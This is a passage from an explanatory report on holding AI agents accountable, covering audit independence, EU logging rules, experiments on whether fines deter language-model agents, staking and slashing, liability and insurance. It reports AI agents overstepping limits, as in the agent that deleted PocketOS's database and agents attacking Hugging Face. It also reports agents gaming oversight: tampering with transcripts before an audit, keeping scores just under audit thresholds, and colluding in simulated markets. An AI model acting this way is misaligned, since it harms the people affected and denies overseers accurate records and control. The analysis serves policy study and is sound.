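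An agent's later explanation of its actions is even weaker evidence, because the model writes it as a new text, based on whatever record of those actions it still has. Crane described the agent that deleted PocketOS's database as having confessed in writing. Such an explanation may be correct, but an auditor has to compare it with other evidence, such as the deletion request that reached Railway.

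### Independence and access

An auditor who depends on the audited company for records can examine only what the company hands over. Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the model behind most of the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and a fixed range of dates. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate.

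OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so readers have to rely on paraphrases for the rest. The investigators were allowed to say whether anything important was missing, and they reported no important redactions beyond those they had marked. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided free computing.

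The investigators also said they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back twice and giving them data that exposed the gaps in its first selection, but it could have refused to do so.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour back to training and assess the developer's fixes. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* went further, calling for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates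 plane crashes. The commenter argued that if companies won't grant this voluntarily, lawmakers should consider requiring it after sufficiently serious incidents.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains a general duty to keep logs, but that duty doesn't apply yet. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use (European Commission, *Article 12*). Companies that put such systems on the market must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and operators must keep logs for the same minimum period (European Commission, *Article 26*).

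These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by product-safety law, such as those in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

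A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Even then, many agents will fall outside these rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An assistant that screens job applicants is probably high-risk, while one that pays invoices probably isn't.

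The Act is also vague about what a log must contain. It lists specific items only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that it gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems. Article 12 doesn't mention the policy in force, the user's authority or protection against tampering. A company could perhaps comply with a log that wouldn't explain the $550 payment. US stock markets have a far more detailed requirement, the consolidated audit trail, which follows every order.

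The same amendment gives stronger powers to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the largest AI models. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can order a company to provide access to such a system and explain it, require the company to preserve data, and appoint independent auditors. It can also charge the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses an inspection.

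## Does the threat of a penalty change what an AI agent does?

The AI Office's daily fines give a company a reason to let inspectors in. An AI agent usually has no money of its own to lose, and Kolt doubts that fines, prison or disgrace would deter one. Several research groups have tested how agents built on language models respond to penalties, with very different results.

### Becker's condition and its rivals

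The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated a potential lawbreaker as someone who weighs a gain against an expected loss. A penalty deters a violation when:

gain < detection probability × penalty

Suppose an operator would gain $1,000 by breaking a rule, and an auditor has a 5% chance of catching it. A $10,000 fine would cost the operator $500 on average, so breaking the rule would still be profitable. The fine has to exceed $20,000 ($1,000 ÷ 0.05) for breaking the rule to lose money on average. If better auditing raises the chance of catching it to 50%, any fine above $2,000 is enough.

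A penalty deters only someone who values what it takes away, knows roughly how large and how likely it is, and acts on a comparison of the penalty with the gain. The party that collects the gain must also be the one that bears the penalty. In the simplest version of this comparison, a 5% chance of losing $20,000 deters as much as a 50% chance of losing $2,000, since both cost $1,000 on average. People don't quite behave that way. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites research finding that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

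Other theories give penalties a smaller role. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) compares Becker's account with two of them. On Tyler's account, people obey mainly because they regard the authority behind a rule as legitimate, so who made the rule matters more than the size of the fine. On the social-norms account of Sunstein and McAdams, people learn from a law what others approve of and expect. A fine can weaken that lesson. Gneezy and Rustichini found that when daycare centres introduced a fine for late pickups, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

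### Purchasing agents and the price of a fine

Okamoto and colleagues tested these theories on twelve models, each playing a company's purchasing assistant told to keep costs low and deliveries quick. The assistant had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges, and an environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the regulation cost at least $2,400 more.

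Some prompts said nothing about enforcement. Others described an "unlikely" audit with a $2,400 fine, a "possible" audit with a $4,800 fine, or a "likely" audit with a $7,200 fine. By Becker's condition, the $2,400 fine could not deter anyone, because it would only equal the saving even if detection were certain. The $4,800 fine would deter only if the probability of detection were above 50%, and the $7,200 fine only if it were above 33%.

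The researchers also varied the wording, so that some prompts told the assistant to use certified suppliers and others only stated that the regulation existed. Each figure below is the share of up to 25 trials in which the model chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Wording | No penalty mentioned | Unlikely audit, $2,400 fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Command | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Command | 100% | 34% |
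| Gemma 4 31B | Command | 100% | 48% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Statement | 93% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Statement | 60% | 8% |

For several models, mentioning a small fine was much worse than mentioning no fine. When the prompt described a likely audit and the $7,200 fine, Gemini again obeyed the command every time.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this with the daycare result and argue that ordinary deterrence theory can't explain it. But the prompts with a small fine also described an audit as unlikely. Without any information about enforcement, the model may have treated breaking the law as risky. If so, the new information lowered the expected penalty, and Becker's theory would predict the same drop. A prompt that described audits as unlikely without mentioning a fine would help separate the two explanations.

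Five of the twelve models, however, obeyed the command in every trial even with the small fine, which fits the legitimacy account better. Across all the wordings and fines, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply.

Mentioning in the prompt that a peer company had been fined also had a large effect. Under the small fine, it raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. The models may have revised their estimate of the risk, or they may have taken obedience to be normal. Whether an agent changes its conduct because another agent disapproves of it is a separate question, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes as unanswered.

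Pressure from inside the company often outweighed the regulation. Compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, even with the regulation stated as a fact and the small fine in place. Adding an instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked fully restored compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

The agents in this experiment only recommended a supplier in a chat, and nobody collected a fine. The company would have had to pay the threatened fine, so the results show how agents weigh a penalty on the operator they act for, but not whether they respond to a penalty on themselves.

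### A market with fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, did impose fines. In their simulated market, two firms make the same two products, and each firm's language model decides how much of each to produce every round. The firms can earn more by dividing the market, with each concentrating on a different product. The models couldn't talk to each other, but earlier research had found that they could still arrive at this arrangement by watching the market.

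The researchers tested the agents with no rules, with a written prohibition in the prompt, and with a system of sanctions. Under the sanctions, a program checked the market figures for signs of collusion. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm. The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in various pairings.

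| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

These agents come close to meeting Becker's assumptions. Their task was to maximise profit, the fines came out of that profit, and a program did the checking, so fatigue was not a factor. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the sanctions around essentially the same condition, with the extra profit from collusion as the gain.

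The threat alone did not achieve this, however. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so most agents changed course after a warning or a fine. Every round, the prompt also gave each agent its current status and advice on returning to good standing. No group received these notices without the fines, so the advice may explain part of the improvement. The program also looked for collusion using much the same measures the researchers used to score collusion. Agents could therefore have learned to keep their figures below the thresholds while still colluding to some degree, which the researchers list as a limitation.

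### A town where punishment failed

Hyland-Wood and colleagues reported in November 2026 on a simulated town of ten agents that work, vote and talk to each other, and can also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. All ten ran on a Grok model, chosen because a Grok population had been the most violent in an earlier simulation, Emergence World. One agent, Anchor, was asked in its character profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations".

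The first study, with 21 runs, was mainly about prevention. In three runs, a gate that blocked all four crimes stopped 87 attempts, and no crimes took place. One of those three towns still collapsed because agents ran out of energy and died. Merely recording every action with a digital signature made no clear difference. The researchers also tried gates that allowed a limited number of each crime. No run exceeded its limits, but in one the agents started punching once they had reached their limit for intimidation.

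The second study, of 26 runs, compared the gate with punishment. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and an agent lost points if a report against it was proven. Across five runs of each condition, agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 when proof depended on witnesses, 260 when the signed record supplied the proof, and none with the gate. This was a poor test of punishment because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and they reported only 54 of the 527 crimes in the two punishment conditions.

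The third study therefore let agents report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses, and there were fewer crimes with the record (118 against 154, over five runs each). But Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes in total and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After 49 of the sanctions, the punished agent committed another crime, typically within about one simulated hour. Of the other 8 sanctions, 7 came in the last two hours of a run. Agents also committed 32 crimes against those who had reported them.

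Becker's condition would have predicted much of this. An act of intimidation earned an agent 80 points of Influence, a score that raised its wages, and a proven report lost the offender 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points when the record proved every report and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses, both less than the gain. To make intimidation unprofitable, the penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points with the record and about 500 with witnesses.

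But Anchor probably wasn't making this calculation. In its written reasoning, it treated a report as more conflict, which its profile called for. A penalty of 1,000 points would have been a better test of whether Anchor could be deterred at all, but the researchers didn't try one.

The other nine agents may have responded. They committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 with witnesses. Their prompts also differed, since agents with the signed record read that a reported crime "is always proven". The researchers acknowledge that the statement, the proof itself or both could have caused the drop. With five runs of each kind, the drop could also be due to chance.

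The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations and combined a gate with punishment. When one organisation hosted the system and ran it honestly, no crimes took place. The researchers then programmed the host to cheat in favour of its own agents. One of those agents, Anchor, committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 genuine complaints, but it upheld all 55 of its own false ones and punished innocent agents for them. The same tricks failed when every organisation checked each action for itself. The agents didn't adapt to the dishonest host. Those from the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded.

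Across the studies, the researchers' own gates blocked 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs and let none through. The agents had no way to attack the gates, so this result follows from the design. Two of the researchers designed the system that kept the shared record, and all three designed the rules that ran on it, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published all their data.

### Punishment between players

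Economists often study punishment with a public-goods game, and Teo (2026) ran one with language models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing a token costs its owner 0.6 but earns the group 1.6. In some games, players can then pay one token to take three from someone else. Keeping all 20 tokens leaves a player 12 better off than contributing them all, so losing 15 to punishment would more than cancel the gain.

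In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. With six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, the same option lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

These results don't show that the models ignore punishment. The prompts in Teo's appendix that ask for a contribution don't mention punishment, so an agent may not have known about the threat when it chose. Three of the six models also tended to punish the players who contributed most, which gave everyone a reason to contribute less. And the models had less room to improve than people did, since they already contributed 8 to 16 tokens in the final round without punishment.

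Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied how models treat other players when they can either reward or punish them. In an earlier human experiment, people handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward. The models' ratios ranged from 0.00 to 0.88, so all of them rewarded more often than they punished. Groups of Llama 3.3 agents still contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people did, while groups using o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, contributed 5.4.

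If agents rarely punish one another, the expected penalty for breaking a rule that relies on them to do so will be low. But the researchers ran these games between January and March 2025, on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and early reasoning models from OpenAI. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so someone would need to repeat the experiment before an operator could rely on the results.

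Findings about people are not a safe substitute for findings about AI agents. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of twelve models reproduced the usual human decline in contributions to a public good over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate with or betray the other, none of the twelve cooperated at a rate within the human range.

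### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in what the agents knew about the penalty and in what their instructions told them to pursue.

| Experiment | What the agent knew | What it was trying to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Its status and penalties, every round | Maximise profit | Much less collusion |
| Purchasing | The odds and size of a fine on the company | Keep costs low | Small fines often backfired |
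| Town | How enforcement worked, and its own sanctions | Create conflict (Anchor) | Anchor carried on |
| Public goods | Perhaps nothing about punishment when contributing | No stated goal | Slightly lower contributions |

A language model produces its next step from its trained weights and the text it is given. If a bank fines the payment assistant's operator and nobody tells the assistant, the fine can't affect its next transfer. In the market, however, software put every warning and fine into the prompt.

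The agent also needs a reason to avoid the penalty. An agent that maximises profit has one when the fine comes out of that profit, whereas Anchor's profile gave it a reason to welcome trouble. An operator could tell the assistant to avoid fines, but the threat would then be only as strong as any other instruction in a prompt. The purchasing agents' response to urgent deadlines suggests that an ordinary request can easily override such an instruction.

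Penalties during training work differently because they change the model itself. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to earn high scores from an automatic judge with known blind spots. They randomly audited some answers with a more reliable judge and subtracted a fine if the first score had been too high. Training made the models less likely to give answers that lost points, even though they never read a threat.

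In this experiment, auditing 20% of answers with mild fines improved quality more than auditing 2% with fines ten times as large, which barely beat no audits. Becker's simplest model instead predicts that frequent small fines and rare large ones should work equally well if they cost the same on average. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent in training can learn only from fines that are actually imposed, and rare fines provide few examples.

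Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only answers with suspiciously high scores. Slightly more answers than expected then scored just below the level that triggered an audit, an early sign that the models were learning to avoid the audit as well as the fault. Agents in the Hugging Face break-in similarly responded to an expected audit by tampering with their transcripts.

Penalties during training can also work on much simpler programs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a study of pricing programs that learn by trial and error. As the penalty for charging more than the market average rose, collusion fell almost to zero. Little can be inferred from such results about fining a deployed agent, because its model's weights normally stay fixed and it learns nothing from a fine unless the developer trains it again.

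Without retraining, a sanction can have a lasting effect only if information about it reaches a later run. The market agents kept notes from round to round, but many agents start each task with no record of the last one. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for shared databases that agents edit, therefore treats sanctions on agents without memory mainly as a way to contain them, by slowing them down or removing privileges, and to signal to the operator that something needs fixing.

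Okamoto and colleagues suggest that giving an agent a memory of past penalties might produce more durable compliance. But an agent that remembers breaking a rule without consequences might also comply less. When their prompts mentioned that a peer had escaped an audit, compliance fell by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok.

### Penalties that work through the operator

Grossi and colleagues noted that a penalty that has no effect on an agent can still give the people behind the agent a reason to redesign it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organisations that run agents. Becker's assumptions fit a company much better than a language model, because a company has money to lose, remembers past fines and can change the agent. Someone who had to pay for Anchor's crimes could have deleted the line about physical confrontations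 from its profile, which would probably have done more to prevent those crimes than the 54 sanctions did.

This is a strong reply, but it holds only if the operator chooses a remedy that works. The cheapest response to a fine would be to add "obey the law" to the prompt, but when the researchers did that, most of the purchasing agents still broke the regulation under deadline pressure. A gate that rejects uncertified suppliers would be more reliable.

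Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amounts of fines out of prompts for models that treat fines as a business cost. But if breaking the rule is cheaper for the operator than following it, hiding the amounts from the agent doesn't change the operator's own incentive. To change that, a regulator has to make the expected fine larger than the operator's gain. If the probability of detection is low, the fine itself may have to be more than the operator owns.

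## Who pays when the agent has nothing to lose?

Suppose an operator owns $2,000, and an auditor has a 5% chance of catching it when it breaks a rule. A $2,000 fine would cost the operator $100 on average, and so would a $20,000 fine, because the operator can't pay more than it owns. If the violation earns more than $100, no fine will deter this operator.

This is the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, counts as judgment-proof anyone who can't pay in full for the harm they might cause, which can include large companies. The most that any fine can threaten, on average, is:

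detection probability × offender's assets

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that earlier writers used the same terms for offenders who escape detection and offenders who can't pay. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If better auditing raised the chance of detection to 50%, this operator could face an expected fine of $1,000. With detection still at 5%, the operator would need to have $20,000 at risk for the same effect.

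Someone who can't pay for all the harm also has too little reason to prevent it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage as if it did $30,000. Suppose an operator with $30,000 runs an agent that has a 10% chance each year of destroying a customer's data, worth $100,000. A $2,000 gate would cut the risk to 5%. That would prevent $5,000 of harm on average, so the gate is worth buying. But it would save the operator only $1,500 (5% of $30,000), so the operator won't buy it.

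### Small wallets and thin companies

The harm an agent can cause depends little on how much money it holds. An assistant with $50 in a prepaid account can email a customer list to a stranger, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database didn't need any money to do it. Kolt cites a discussion of making AI programs legal persons that would pay damages from their own assets. Unless somebody funded those assets generously, the agent would be judgment-proof too.

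Operators can be judgment-proof as well, sometimes on purpose. A start-up with $2,000 can run a hundred agents, because renting a model is cheap. A richer owner can put each agent in a separate company, so that victims with a claim against one company can't collect from the others. Courts sometimes make the owners pay anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but victims can't count on it.

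Once the possible harm exceeds what the operator owns, any further harm costs the operator nothing. A company with $2,000 loses the same amount whether its agent does $5,000 or $5 million of damage, so it has no financial reason to buy a safeguard that would only limit the damage to $5,000.

### Deposits and escrow

An operator that posts a deposit before its agent starts work can't spend or hide that money later. Whoever funded the deposit has a reason to take care, but only to avoid losing that amount. A $2,000 deposit leaves $98,000 of a $100,000 loss uncovered.

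Requiring a deposit as large as the worst possible harm keeps out people who ought to be allowed in. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but, because accidents are rare, does about $100,000 on average. An owner who could pay $100,000 should be able to run the plant if it is worth that much to them, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude them. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) proves that, in a simple model, the best requirement is always smaller than the full harm.

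In that model, asset requirements work only by keeping poorer people out. They don't make those who remain more careful, because each person already stands to lose everything they own. But an owner who has to move $20,000 into a company that previously held $2,000 has more to lose from the company's mistakes.

Escrow is a deposit for a single deal. A third party or a program holds the buyer's payment until the seller has done the work. ERC-8183, a draft standard for agents that hire each other on Ethereum, uses escrow. The client locks up the payment, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client. If the deadline passes without a decision, the client can reclaim the payment.

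Escrow gives the provider a reason to deliver, and the client can't refuse to pay for work the evaluator has accepted. But the provider risks only its fee. If a client pays an agent $50 to tidy a database and the agent deletes it, escrow returns the $50 but doesn't cover the lost data. The outcome also depends on the evaluator, which may be careless, biased or working with one of the parties.

### How Ethereum takes a stake

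Ethereum has the best-tested system of automatic penalties on deposits. Computers called validators propose new blocks of transactions and vote on which version of the ledger is correct. To take part, someone must deposit at least 32 ether for each validator. The network slashes a validator, meaning that it takes part of this stake, for three offences, which *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* describes:

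- signing two different blocks for the same turn
- casting two conflicting votes for the same checkpoint in the ledger
- casting a vote that "surrounds" another, such as one linking checkpoint 2 to 5 after one linking checkpoint 3 to 4

In each case the validator has contradicted itself in writing. The proof consists of two messages with the same validator's signature, and any computer on the network can check it. Slashing then goes like this:

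1. Another validator includes the two messages in a block and earns a small reward.
2. The offender immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or about 0.008 ether out of 32.
3. The network removes it from its duties and locks up the remaining stake for about 36 days. During this time the offender pays small penalties as if it were offline.
4. On day 18 it pays a correlation penalty, which depends on how much stake other offenders have lost the right to use at around the same time.

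Step 2 used to cost 1/32 of the balance, or one ether for a validator with 32 ether. Ethereum reduced this penalty in the Pectra upgrade of May 2025, which also let one validator hold up to 2,048 ether. A validator of that size now immediately loses half an ether, compared with the 64 ether that mike and barnabé (2023) calculated it would lose under the old rule in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*.

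The correlation penalty is the important one. eth2book.info's *Slashing* gives the formula, where B is the offender's balance, S is the combined balance of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after, and T is all the ether staked on the network:

correlation penalty = the smaller of B and 3 × S × B ÷ T

Suppose validators have staked 24 million ether in total, as they had in 2023. A validator with 32 ether then pays:

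| Validators slashed at around the same time | Share of all stake | Correlation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One | Almost 0% | 0.0001 ether |
| 7,500 | 1% | 0.96 ether |
| 75,000 | 10% | 9.6 ether |
| 250,000 | One third | 32 ether |

An isolated offender also pays about 0.07 ether for missed duties, by mike and barnabé's estimate. The initial penalty brings its total loss to about 0.076 ether, or 0.24% of its stake. If a third of the network offends together, each offender loses its entire stake.

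One validator contradicting itself is probably a mistake and does little damage, but if a third of them do it, the network could finalise two conflicting versions of the ledger. The formula therefore treats simultaneous offences as a likely attack.

### Mostly accidents

Ethereum has slashed several hundred validators since 2020, out of well over a million. According to eth2book.info, nearly all of these slashings were accidents in which someone ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps so that one could take over if the other failed, and the machines signed conflicting messages. The site's author, Ben Edgington, argued for removing the initial penalty because it had only punished small operators for setting up their machines badly.

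The one known exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. US prosecutors say that in April 2023 an attacker used a validator to exploit a flaw in the relay and took about $25 million from automated traders. The network slashed the validator, which cost the attacker little more than one ether, then worth less than $2,000. Ethereum had set its penalties to protect the ledger, and they did almost nothing against a theft from its users.

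These cases don't show how many attacks slashing has deterred. Mass offences may be absent because slashing deters them or because few people wanted to attack.

### Offences that a program can prove

Slashing works on Ethereum partly because detection is nearly certain. Only one honest participant has to notice the conflicting messages, and eth2book.info reports that volunteers have been enough so far. The penalty therefore doesn't have to be many times the gain, as it would if detection were unlikely.

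"Gave bad advice" is a different kind of offence because no pair of signed messages can prove it. If an agent recommends a supplier that later goes bankrupt, the advice may have been careless or just unlucky. A person or a model has to decide which, and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an honest agent gives advice 1,000 times a year, clients dispute 10% of it, and the judge wrongly rules against the agent in 5% of disputes. The agent would lose its $2,000 stake five times a year, a total of $10,000, and honest operators would leave.

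Of the three rules in Ray's example, the payment cap suits slashing best, if the assistant signs its transfers on a shared ledger. Slashing can also enforce the revocation rule if everyone trusts the clock. It doesn't suit the ban on emailing personal data, because somebody has to interpret the email to decide whether it broke the rule.

A gate can usually block any payment that a program could later prove was over the cap, so slashing is more useful when nobody controls a point that every action passes through. For example, an agent might sign contracts to sell the same concert ticket to two buyers. Neither buyer's software could have blocked the sale, because each had access to only one contract, but the two signatures together prove the fraud.

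### Should AI agents post stakes?

In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), agents from different owners post stakes before competing for work, and a register links each agent to a responsible person. Automatic checks can freeze suspicious work, but people decide on sanctions, which the owner bears. This gives the owner a reason to supervise the agent, and a claim can exceed the stake if the owner has other money. The system relies on the register naming the real owner and on most owners being reasonable.

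A stake has to meet Becker's condition just as a fine does, so deterring a violation that gains $1,000 and has a 5% chance of detection takes a stake of more than $20,000. If money costs the operator 5% a year, locking up $20,000 costs $1,000 a year for each agent, even if the agent never breaks a rule. A large company can afford this more easily than a small one. Raising the detection probability to 50% would cut the necessary stake to $2,000 and the annual cost to $100.

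An agent might also use one stake to back many deals at once. If it cheats 50 customers out of $100 each, it gains $5,000 and can lose only its $2,000 stake, even if everyone finds out.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes that every contract state a penalty, and that the penalties on an agent's open contracts together not exceed a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the agent's worst result in three tests, which measure whether it keeps to constraints, resists invented facts and responds properly to ethical pressure. It falls over time unless the agent passes the tests again. An agent that delegates work to another remains liable for the other agent's violations.

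Baxi proves that this limits an agent's "economic exposure", but the paper defines exposure as the total penalties written into the contracts. A contract with a $500 penalty still counts as $500 if the agent does $50,000 of damage. The scheme also covers only tasks whose results a program can check, so it leaves out most advice.

Agents that share a model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 operators each post a $2,000 stake, and a fault in the model leads every agent to do $10,000 of damage in the same week. The stakes would cover only $2 million of the $10 million in damage. If the system copied Ethereum's correlation penalty, every operator would lose its whole stake over a fault that none of them caused or could have repaired.

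A correlation penalty would at least give operators a reason to use different models. Ethereum's penalties are meant to encourage similar variety in validators' software. But an operator choosing an AI model has only a few leading developers to pick from, and may reasonably prefer the most reliable model even if everyone else uses it. The developer, the only party able to fix the fault, would also not pay the penalty unless it had posted a stake too.

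### Making the operator or the developer pay

Shavell (1986) considers extending liability from the party that caused the harm to others connected with it, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. This reduces risk to the extent that the other party has money to lose and can control what happens.

An operator controls its agent's tools, permissions and gate, so having to pay for what the agent does gives it a reason to set these up carefully. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper also argues that an operator can't escape liability because an agent's exact mistake was unpredictable. After so many published incidents, an operator should know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions.

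Operator liability leaves victims uncovered when the operator has no money, and the form of liability affects how much care such an operator takes. Under strict liability, the operator pays for any harm its agent causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Recall the operator with $30,000 that wouldn't buy a $2,000 gate:

| Rule | Expected cost without the gate | Expected cost with the gate |
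|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| Negligence | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Under strict liability, the gate costs the operator more than it saves, but under negligence the operator buys it because doing so removes all liability. Shavell shows that negligence generally encourages care better than strict liability when people can't pay for all the harm they cause. The drawbacks are that victims get nothing when a careful operator's agent harms them, and that courts have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months.

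Developers usually have more money than operators, and only they can correct a fault in the model. Making them liable would give them a reason to test for such faults and to restrict risky uses. But a developer can't easily tell whether an operator has given an agent the password to the operator's only database. If the developer pays for every accident and charges all operators the same price, careful operators pay for the accidents of careless ones. Splitting liability according to who could have prevented the harm avoids this, though it takes good records to work out who that was.

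### Compulsory insurance

Operators who can't pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. Governments therefore make some insurance compulsory, as most US states do for drivers.

Shavell's 2005 paper illustrates how compulsory liability insurance can help. A person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so the person faces much more of the real cost when deciding whether to go ahead. Insurance can also give them more reason to be careful, because cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves an uninsured person $100 but could cut an insured person's premium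 by $500.

Compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell how careful each customer is. If it can't, customers pay the same premium whatever they do, and they no longer fear losing their own money. In Shavell's model, people with full compulsory insurance then take no care at all, which is less than they would take with no insurance requirement. A deposit avoids this problem because it keeps their own money at risk.

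An insurer may be able to judge an agent's operator better than it can judge a driver, because it can test the gate, read the logs and check which tools the agent has. But the operator can change the model or the prompt after the inspection, so the insurer needs continuing access to the records, or the right to refuse a claim if the set-up has changed.

Insurers have been cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, so an operator with ordinary business insurance may have no cover for what its agent does. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering a specialist policy in 2025 that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The insurer can measure such a drop, but the policy may not help a customer whose agent makes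 a serious mistake while performing as well as expected.

Shared models are a problem for insurers as well. Suppose 1,000 insured agents each have a 1% chance a year of doing $10,000 of damage. The insurer expects $100,000 in claims a year, and if the agents fail independently, the total will usually be fairly close to that. If they all depend on one model with a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere, the average is the same, but there are no claims in most years and $10 million in claims in about one year in 100. An insurer that has collected $100,000 a year could then go bankrupt, leaving the victims unpaid.

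### The law in late 2026

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames OpenAI rather than "rogue" AI systems. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

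According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), California wants a court order, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The penalties per defendant would be $200,000 if it counted 80 incidents, or $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack.

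OpenAI can afford either amount, so the court order may matter more than the fine. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). OpenAI both developed and operated these agents, so the case may not settle who pays when a customer deploys the agent.

Members of Congress have proposed making it easier to hold developers responsible, but none of the proposals had become law by early December. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Several senators from both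 parties want criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The threat of prison can deter people who have no money to lose, although Shavell notes that imprisonment is expensive for society.

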